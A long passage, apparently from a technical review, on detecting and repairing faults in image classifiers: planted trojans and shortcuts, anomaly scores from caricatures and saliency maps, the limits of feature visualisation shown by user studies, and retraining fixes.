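Researchers can also plant a fault by biasing the training data so that the network learns a shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues did this with chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a partly collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with a collapsed lung also had a device. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by the network's sensitivity to them. Of the top 50 sentences for "collapsed lung", 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on all the data.

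The biased network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.68 on the normal test set and 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, so it had probably learned the shortcut. This fault is more like a natural one than a relabelled fork is, but Nicolson and colleagues knew what they had planted when they counted the sentences. The result would also be hard to interpret without a comparison, because the ordinary network's 13 sentences could reflect a weaker shortcut in the original data or errors in the conversion.

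#### Searching an ordinary network

Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on a smaller ImageNet network without planted trojans. They found that patches showing cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches showing young children made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. They attribute both errors to biases in the dataset. Other patches worked because the network represented different things similarly, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales.

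For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers searched for patches that would change the network's prediction to each of the five classes it most often confused with that class. Of the 50,000 natural patches that SNAFUE selected, 6.9% changed the prediction to the intended class in at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from real photographs of the target class did so 10.4% of the time, so the successful patches had a considerable effect given that they mostly showed something else. The method was much weaker between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked in at least half of the photographs.

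## Can reconstructions tell a faulty network from a sound one?

The trojan surveys started from a network with known faults. Reconstructions could also help a developer find out whether a new classifier has a fault at all, but only if a faulty network's reconstructions differ noticeably from a sound one's. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *Auditing Visualizations* on networks with known abnormalities. They compared the pictures with software, so their results don't depend on whether a person can recognise a trigger.

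### Twelve normal networks and 24 abnormal ones

Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. The 24 abnormal networks were also ResNet-50s.

| What was unusual about the training | Networks | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the photographs | 3 | 40% or less |
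| Adversarial training | 6 | Noticeably lower for most |
| Photographs repainted in unrelated styles | 1 | 60% |
| A trojan | 6 | At most 1 point lower |
| The number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner | 4 | Much lower only if every photograph had the number |
| One class missing | 3 | Almost unchanged overall, 0% on the missing class |
| Blurred faces | 1 | Less than 1 point lower |

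A developer would notice most of the problems in the first three rows from the test accuracy. The 14 networks in the other rows are more realistic debugging cases. Denain and Steinhardt call these anomalies subtle because the networks mostly behave normally until they receive particular kinds of images.

Four of the five methods in the test produce saliency maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the class score along a path from a blank image to the photograph, which gives each pixel a share of the score. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to highlight larger regions. Guided backpropagation sends only positive signals back to the pixels, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

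The fifth method, caricatures, is a reconstruction. The caricature of a photograph x at some layer is the image x′ with the highest value of

⟨f(x′), f(x)⟩

f(x) is the list of the layer's activations for x, and the brackets mean that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a photograph activates a unit for fur at 3 and a unit for grass at 1. The photograph itself gets 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, but an image with activations of 6 and 2 gets 20. Feature inversion would look for an image that gives 3 and 1 again, whereas a caricature exaggerates what the layer responds to.

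### The anomaly score

For each photograph, the program compares the tested network's picture z with the pictures z₁ to z₁₂ from the normal networks. The anomaly score is

A = (average of d(z, zᵢ)) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

The top line averages over the 12 normal networks, and the bottom line averages over all 66 pairs of them. The distance d is measured with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another network, because this matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does.

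Suppose the tested network's pictures are on average 0.30 away from the normal networks' pictures, and the pictures of different normal networks are on average 0.25 apart. The score is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, so the tested network's pictures differ by 20% more than the random seed would explain. This counts as a detection only if every normal network scores lower. If the normal networks score between 0.90 and 1.15, the method has detected the abnormal network. If one of them scores 1.25, it has not, because any threshold low enough to catch the abnormal network would also flag that normal one.

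Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs. For caricatures, they also averaged over seven layers, which required 350 pictures per network. A thirteenth normal network would get the highest score, and so be flagged, about one time in 13 by chance, so a single detection is weak evidence.

### What the methods detected

The table shows how many abnormal networks each method detected.

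| Method | Obvious anomalies (of 10) | Trojans (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures did best on the trojans without using any photograph that contained a trigger, which is the situation where reconstructions ought to be useful. But for the printed number, the closest thing in the test to a hospital's text marker, they detected only one network in four. Integrated gradients had nearly the opposite pattern.

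Denain and Steinhardt don't explain the difference. The number always appeared in the same corner, so a saliency map may have highlighted that corner even when it was empty. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise cars by a white square in the top left corner of the image. On photographs without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and a simpler saliency map did so 56% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM detected only one of the four networks in Denain and Steinhardt's test.

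Caricatures and integrated gradients together would have detected ten of the 14 subtle anomalies. No method detected the other four, even though one of those networks was trained without any images of backpacks. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class hardly changes the features a network learns, because most features serve several classes.

The result for trojans also depends on averaging over layers. Caricatures from a single layer detected between zero and five of the six trojans, depending on the layer. When the researchers used a different network to measure the distances, the average over all layers detected five trojans in one case and six in another. The result for the printed number was one in four each time.

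A distance measured over the whole image might fail to reflect a small but telling detail, such as a digit in the corner of a caricature. But the researchers also looked at some of the pictures. In their example, a network trained with the number on 30% of its photographs produced caricatures that closely resembled those of a normal network.

They designed the test to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Half of the trojans came from tampering with 30% to 50% of the training photographs, far more than in the network that Casper and colleagues used for their surveys. The normal networks were also unusually similar to each other. A developer with one new classifier can't calculate the score without a dozen sound copies to compare it with.

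### Finding the affected images

A developer can't tell from a high score what is wrong with a network. Denain and Steinhardt therefore also tested whether the score was highest for the images on which a network misbehaved. For each network, they took 40 normal photographs and 40 affected ones, such as those with the trigger or the printed number. The AUC is the chance that an affected image gets a higher score than a normal one. With so few images, values between 0.4 and 0.6 can't be distinguished from guessing.

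| Anomaly | Integrated gradients | Caricatures, deepest layer | Caricatures, all seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans | 0.94–0.99 | 0.69–0.93 | 0.37–0.93 |
| Printed number | 0.42–0.85 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.39–0.77 |
| Missing class | 0.46–0.61 | 0.46–0.51 | 0.32–0.67 |
| Blurred faces | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.28–0.82 |

Only about one in eight of the caricatures' AUCs exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for an acceptable result, compared with nearly two in three for the saliency methods. The contrast is sharpest for the six trojaned networks. Caricatures had shown that all six were abnormal, but in most layers they barely distinguished photographs with the trigger from photographs without it. Integrated gradients had detected only one of the six but reliably picked out the photographs with triggers.

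One possible reason is that a trojan slightly alters features throughout the network, which shows up in the caricature of any photograph, while a saliency map changes mainly when there is a trigger to highlight. If so, caricatures are useful for detecting a fault, and saliency maps are useful once the developer has photographs that set it off. The reported number doesn't fit this explanation, since integrated gradients did better at both tasks.

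### Comparing the classes of one network

Some trojan detectors compare the classes within a single network, so they don't need normal networks. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for CLIP models adapted to a new task by adjusting the prompt. It tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. It flags a class as suspicious if a short search reaches an unusually low loss and the resulting trigger makes the model assign many images to that class.

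On one dataset, reconstructed triggers for the trojan's target class worked on 73% to 99% of images, depending on which of four attacks had planted the trojan. These rates were at least 50 percentage points higher than for any other class. In a clean model, the reconstructed trigger for the same class worked on 8% of images, a lower rate than for some other classes.

This is a much clearer separation than the anomaly score gives, but it relies on the trojan affecting only one class. An ordinary classifier may have learned a different shortcut for each of many classes, such as feeders for hummingbirds and flags for flagpoles, and then no class would stand out.

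### White squares in small images

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted a shortcut in every class of four datasets of small images, including handwritten digits and clothing. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image, in a position that depended on the class, so a classifier could identify the class from the square alone. They trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit is connected to every unit of the next layer).

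All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the squares and much worse on images without them. The vision transformers lost the most accuracy and the convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates, which make a network change more at each training step, made this drop in accuracy larger.

To see what the networks had stored, Suhail and Sethi trained an image generator against each frozen classifier, using a method from their earlier *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024). The method rewards the generator for images with three properties that training images tend to have:

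- the classifier assigns them to the class with high confidence;
- the prediction stays the same under small changes to the pixels;
- the loss has a small gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, because training has already adjusted the weights to suit such images.

Further terms favour smooth and varied images. The generator has no access to the training images, so a white square in its output probably comes from the classifier.

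The reconstructions from the vision transformers were distorted and showed mostly traces of the squares. Those from the convolutional networks kept some of the digits or objects, and those from the multilayer perceptrons were in between. The networks fell in the same order in the accuracy tests.

The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on the researchers' own reading of one figure. They knew where the squares were, and they didn't count how many reconstructions showed one or ask anyone else to judge. They also don't show reconstructions from networks trained without the squares. Fel and colleagues found that vision transformers can give poor reconstructions with the older Fourier method even without a planted fault. The distortion may therefore come partly from the type of network, although that would not easily explain traces of squares in the right positions.

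A shorter version of the study, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), adds vision transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch of the image was. According to its summary, these networks in particular ignored almost everything except the shortcut, but according to its main text, they did nearly as well as convolutional networks, and the transformers with positional encodings relied on the squares most. The main text is more plausible, because it describes the accuracy results and because a network that can't locate a patch should have more trouble using a square's position.

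The study shows that reconstructions can contain a shortcut that the network depends on heavily. It doesn't test whether someone unaware of the squares could use the reconstructions to pick out the faulty network. Suhail and Sethi leave testing on less obvious shortcuts in real datasets to future work.

### How other explanations did

Adebayo and colleagues did ask people to judge faulty networks without knowing the fault. They didn't test reconstructions, so their results are useful mainly as a comparison. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. The tasks were to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds. They tested three types of explanation:

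- saliency maps, made with four different methods;
- concept scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has defined with example images;
- influential training images, a ranking of the training images that most affect the network's loss on a given test image.

In the user study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

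| Explanation shown | Not told: sound / faulty | Told: sound / faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective when participants didn't know what to look for. Among those who did know, only the people given concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Saliency maps and concept scores did lower the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant developer might still deploy the classifier.

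#### False alarms

Saliency maps also highlighted artefacts that a network wasn't using. The researchers measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 on networks that did not, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. The difference was larger for the X-rays of hands, at 0.67 and 0.46. With the blurred background, all the saliency methods scored 0.35 or less even on networks that relied on it.

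Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

Later results suggest more caution about concept scores. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to a proportion of the training images, ranging from 0% to 100%, and trained a classifier at each proportion. As the classifiers relied more on the block, their scores for real concepts should have fallen. The correlation between TCAV's scores and the classifiers' actual reliance on real concepts was −0.42 on one dataset and 0.27 on another, where 1 would be perfect.

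### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that the similarity measures in that study are hard to interpret. In their check, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, where a perfect explanation scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of faulty and sound networks without dividing by the usual difference between two sound networks, a step the anomaly score includes.

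Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The test was to identify which explanations came from faulty networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

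| Explanation | Flat shapes: correct | 3D shapes: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For 3D shapes, the heat maps were enough to tell a faulty network from a sound one even when the image contained no artefact and belonged to a class that the fault didn't affect. The researchers could see no obvious sign of the fault in these maps. The explanations therefore contain more information than people in the earlier study could use, although Cardozo and colleagues did not test people.

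This is only a partial reply, because the classifier learned from 70 labelled examples of networks with the same fault. It didn't have to recognise a new kind of artefact, and a developer who could train 70 such networks would already know the fault. The images were also much simpler than photographs. Nobody in either study tried the same test with reconstructions. Denain and Steinhardt's caricatures come closest, and their score can be computed using only normal networks, without examples of the fault.

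Another approach combines many heat maps into a readable summary. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each photograph into named segments, such as "sky" or "person", and records the average heat in each. The table of these averages revealed shortcuts present in only a small share of the photographs, including some that hardly affected accuracy. But the table can include a feature only if the segmentation software isolates it. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation programs on their own images, the programs isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of cases and were ineffective for the stripes and the blurred background.

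## Do synthetic images show how a network handles real photographs?

If activation maximisation produces an image with traces of a white square, the network doesn't necessarily respond to white squares in photographs. The image may excite a unit far more than any photograph does, and may do so through units in earlier layers that photographs of the same thing hardly activate. A developer who relies on the image could spend time on a fault that never affects photographs, or miss one that does.

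Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that synthetic images usually activated the units of a standard ResNet-50 much more strongly than photographs did. In an adversarially robust version, the gap was smaller, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly stronger response. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, got a different result when they compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 inner units of a ResNet-50. Images made with the older Fourier method produced a stronger response than one of these photographs in only 31% of comparisons, and images made with MACO, which fixes the wave magnitudes, did so in 26%. Both methods used MACO's noise and small crops, which probably weakened the response. So the size of the gap depends on how the image was made. A moderate response also doesn't show that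 the network processes a synthetic image the way it processes a photograph.

### Comparing the routes layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check of whether a network processes synthetic images through the same units as photographs. They applied it to the class scores of InceptionV1, because it is clear what a class score should respond to. If an image computed for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do.

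To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then put the result on a scale:

(v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, d is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, and v is the average correlation between a synthetic image and photographs of its class. If s is 0.50, d is 0.30 and v is 0.32 (invented values), the result is 0.1, which means the network would process the synthetic cat only slightly more like a cat than like an aeroplane.

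InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs.

The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a synthetic cat produced activations about as different from those for photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

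The low similarity matters because it continues into layers that respond to parts of objects. It would not matter much if it were limited to the first layers, which respond to edges and colours. The rise near the end is only weak evidence in favour of the synthetic images. The search pushed the image towards a high class score, which makes the layers just before that score more similar whatever happened in earlier layers.

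Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this check by measuring s and d again on other collections of photographs, including one that contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same unfamiliar class much more alike than synthetic images and their matching photographs. An unfamiliar subject is therefore not enough to explain the result.

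The check covers only one network and one method of making images, the one from *Feature Visualization*. It also weights every unit in a layer equally. A synthetic hummingbird could activate the few units that detect feeders just as a real photograph would, but the correlation would be low if its odd textures changed the activations of thousands of other units. A low correlation is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the feeder in the image is irrelevant.

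A high value can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on data where every cow stands on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a developer would probably mistake the unit for a cow detector.

Newer methods try to make synthetic images activate the network more as photographs do. *Feature Accentuation*, which starts its search from a photograph, reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit. Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, matches activations instead of maximising them. For each channel in several layers, it fits the range of activations across the image to the range found in real photographs, usually 50 of them. In a test with five dog breeds, the researchers mapped the activations just before the class scores. VITAL's images landed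 among the photographs of the right breed, while the Fourier images for all five breeds landed together, far from any photograph. VITAL's success here is partly built in, since the method optimises its images to have activations like those of photographs.

All of this assumes that the model's supplier is honest, because someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

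### What the highest point leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues examined mathematically whether a better search could solve the problem, assuming that the search works perfectly. They treated a unit as a function f that turns an image into a response between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses, f_max and f_min. To understand the unit reliably, the user must be able to predict f(x) for any new image x. The researchers considered three standards: predicting the response exactly, predicting it within a chosen margin, and predicting only whether it is closer to f_max or f_min.

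A user who always guesses the midpoint between f_max and f_min is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule based on the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any starting unit, there is another unit with the same two images and the same two responses for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This is true even if the user knows that f is a neural network trained in the normal way.

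The following one-dimensional example, which adapts the functions from their proof, shows why. The input is the share of a bird feeder visible in an image, and the values are the responses of the "hummingbird" units in two invented networks.

| Visible share of the feeder | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
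| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For both networks, activation maximisation produces an image of a complete feeder, with a response of 1, and minimisation produces an image without a feeder, with a response of 0. However, if feeders in photographs are usually half hidden, network A barely responds to them, while network B relies heavily on them as a shortcut. The reconstructions are correct for both networks, but a developer can't tell from them which network needs repair.

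Extra knowledge about the function can help only if it is very restrictive. For each thing a user might know, the table shows whether the two images then guarantee a correct answer under the easiest of the three standards, which requires only predicting whether a new response is closer to the top or the bottom.

| What the user knows about the function | Guarantee? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network | No |
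| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Unlike the searches that failed with several inputs, the search on the two-number network, c + 2b, revealed the weights because a penalty on large values stopped it at (1, 2). If the inputs can only range from 0 to 1 and there is no penalty, each one goes to its upper limit, and the search ends at (1, 1) for both c + 2b and 2c + b. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make such functions predictable. A real classifier is not a straight-line function, though, so the ratio of feeder to bird in its reconstruction can't simply be read as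 a ratio of weights.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the researchers leave open how often training produces a misleading unit. They found a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People understood the units with straighter paths somewhat better (the correlation between turning and understanding was −0.36). A second measure of straightness, taken over the whole path, showed no relation to understanding.

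The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs over synthetic images, because two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs and respond differently to all the others. Researchers had to test people to find out which kind of image helps them more in practice.

### Which images help people predict a response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and, in most conditions, others that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The explanatory images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet.

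| Explanatory images for each unit | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 23 | About 65% | 73% |

People who saw no explanatory images in the first experiment did little better than guessing, so the synthetic images clearly helped. But the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants, and choosing units with a reputation for clear visualisations made no significant difference.

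Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to tell people how a network treats natural images. That is a reasonable reply if the goal is to predict a unit's response, but it is less convincing for debugging, because a person can answer correctly by matching whole scenes. For example, if the nine photographs and one of the two new ones show hummingbirds at feeders, the person can easily choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the feeder.

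Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to addressing that question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. One square was in the position that reduced the unit's response most, and the other was in the position that reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the stronger response. The study recruited 323 online workers and used the answers of 50 for each type of explanatory image.

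| Explanatory images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important part | 66–67% |

Photographs no longer had an advantage, but synthetic images had none over photographs. This is disappointing because synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes a response, whereas a photograph of a dog's face always shows the eyes and the rest of the face together. Mixing five photographs with four synthetic images didn't help either, although researchers often recommend looking at both.

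None of the explanations helped much. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without any knowledge of the unit, gave 63% correct answers. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online workers. The large squares may have limited what anyone could achieve, since a square often covers more than the part that matters. (Fel and colleagues later used the same kind of task to test MACO.)

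### More networks and harder questions

Both of these studies used InceptionV1, and synthetic images might be more helpful for newer networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every comparison. This was true even for an adversarially robust ResNet-50, although its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of the standard version.

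The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the photographs that produced the most extreme responses with ones from the 99th percentile, meaning that about 1% of photographs activated the unit more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with photographs. The problem with networks A and B therefore arises in practice, since people who had seen what produces the highest responses could hardly predict responses that were only a little lower. A shortcut that affects many ordinary photographs may work mainly at those lower levels.

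Even the scores on the easy questions may be inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weakly activating photographs to rule out one of the answers. The original scores of 83% and 80% are 33 and 30 points above guessing, but only 23 and 26 points above what people achieve with uninformative examples.

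Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task, which participants could solve by ruling out the wrong answer, with one that asked them to locate a feature. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heat maps, then clicked where they expected the network to detect the feature in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, they scored 86 for an ordinary vision transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels. When other participants described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, even though their descriptions of those features agreed least. A developer's confidence in their interpretation of a visualisation is therefore a poor guide to whether that interpretation is right. Participants always saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, so we can't tell from this study which of them helped.

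Better synthetic images may narrow the gap. In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues asked people to describe images of ImageNet classes without telling them the class. Descriptions of VITAL's images were considerably closer to the class names than descriptions of images from three other methods. But the comparison included only synthetic images, and it measured how well people recognised the intended class rather than how well they could predict the network's response to a photograph. Borowski's and Zimmermann's groups tested images made with the older method, so their tests would need to be repeated with newer images to show how far their results still hold.

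### Faults that the photographs can't show

The questions and explanatory photographs in these studies all came from ImageNet, so the studies didn't test combinations that ImageNet lacks. Those are the cases where someone debugging a classifier most needs synthetic images.

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of dumbbells, all in somebody's hand, and no other photographs of arms. One unit responds to the shape of the weight and another to arms. Both respond to the same 100 photographs, so they could have the same nine top examples. People who saw these examples could correctly answer every question drawn from the collection about either unit, but they couldn't tell that the arm unit ignores dumbbells. Only an image from outside the collection, such as an arm on its own, can distinguish the two units.

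Activation maximisation can produce that image even if nobody has collected or thought of it. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues' search started from plain grey and produced an image of a feeder without a bird. Synthetic images also helped people find several of the triggers planted in Casper and colleagues' benchmark.

This advantage is in tension with attempts to keep synthetic images close to photographs. VITAL picks its reference photographs for a class at random from that class. If they all show an arm, matching their activations will tend to put an arm in the synthetic image, whether or not the class score depends on it. Görgün and colleagues can reduce this effect by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. When they did so for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the stem largely disappeared and the cap remained. By default, they don't use the weighting for classes,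 because people find a complete object easier to understand. Someone debugging a classifier would probably prefer the weighted version, since it is closer to what the network uses. Neither version can be expected to show an object that none of the reference photographs contain.

### Turning a hypothesis into evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. In debugging, a reconstruction can therefore suggest a hypothesis, such as "the network mistakes feeders for hummingbirds". A second reconstruction made in the same way can't confirm it, because the network may process both images differently from real photographs.

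The evidence must come from photographs in which the suspected feature and the object appear separately. To test the feeder, a developer could photograph 100 gardens without hummingbirds three times each, once with a feeder, once with a lantern of similar size in the same place, and once with neither. The table shows three possible results, with invented counts of the photographs the network labels "hummingbird".

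| Photographs of 100 gardens | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a feeder | 60 | 3 | 60 |
| With a lantern | 4 | 2 | 55 |
| With neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Result 1 confirms the hypothesis. In result 2, a feeder alone does not make the network predict "hummingbird", even if the exaggerated feeder in the reconstruction did. The feeder could still raise the score when a bird is present, so the developer should also compare photographs of hummingbirds with and without feeders. In result 3, feeders do cause the mistake, but so does almost any hanging object, so the hypothesis is too narrow. Without testing photographs of lanterns, the developer might collect hundreds of photographs of feeders for retraining and leave most of the fault uncorrected.

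The developer should choose the photographs without using the network, so that the counts also show how common the mistake is. The feeders should vary in size and visibility, because a test with only large, complete feeders could not distinguish network A from network B. Collecting such photographs of a garden takes some patience, but there may be none to collect for a rare combination of disease and hospital equipment. The developer then has to use edited scans, and the edit might change something else as well.

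## Does finding a spurious feature lead to a better model?

Once photographs confirm that a feeder alone makes a network predict "hummingbird", the developer still has to fix the problem. Each of the four main fixes needs something that the diagnosis doesn't provide.

| Option | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Collect or reweight photographs | Photographs of the rare combinations, and a way to identify them |
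| Retrain on counterexamples | Images in which the feature changed but the class did not, and someone to check their labels |
| Edit the network | Access to the weights, and a unit or group of units that carries the feature |
| Restrict where people use the model | A way to recognise the affected images during use |

A repair is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct if nobody knew about the fault beforehand and the researchers did not use the test photographs to find or repair it. Few studies meet both conditions.

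### Choosing better photographs

The cheapest option is to reuse the training photographs. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's core and spurious labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and used them to rank photographs. For each photograph x of a class, they computed

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The sum covers the n units that people marked as spurious for the class. Here rᵢ(x) is the response of unit i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. The value is high for an otter in rippling water and low for an otter on land.

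They then compared each network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class. All 89 ImageNet models did worse on the photographs without the spurious features, by 10 to 30 percentage points. To repair five of the networks, the researchers retrained only the final layer, using the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each of 357 classes. They stopped when the gap fell below 5 points. Retraining reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap.

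Nobody had planted these faults, and all the test photographs are real. But the same units determined which photographs to train on, which to test on and when to stop, so the smaller gap is not independent evidence of a repair. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls where the spurious feature is present. For example, if a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% with the feature and rises from 70% to 77% without it, the gap shrinks by 17 points, but 10 of those points come from the fall in accuracy.

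If the rare photographs don't exist, the developer has to make them. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a network that had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. Adding the patch to photographs of other objects changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The repair used correctly labeled images, about half of them showing other objects with the patch and half showing automobiles without it. The patch then changed about 10.1% of predictions, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Although the repair was designed with exact knowledge of the fault, the repaired network was still about eight times as sensitive to the patch as the clean one.

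### Retraining on generated counterexamples

A counterfactual can supply the missing image without anyone naming the spurious feature. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this idea counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. For a classifier that detects blond hair, the method works as follows.

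1. Take a photograph of a blonde woman and edit it, using a diffusion model, until the classifier predicts "not blond".
2. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the hair colour really changed.
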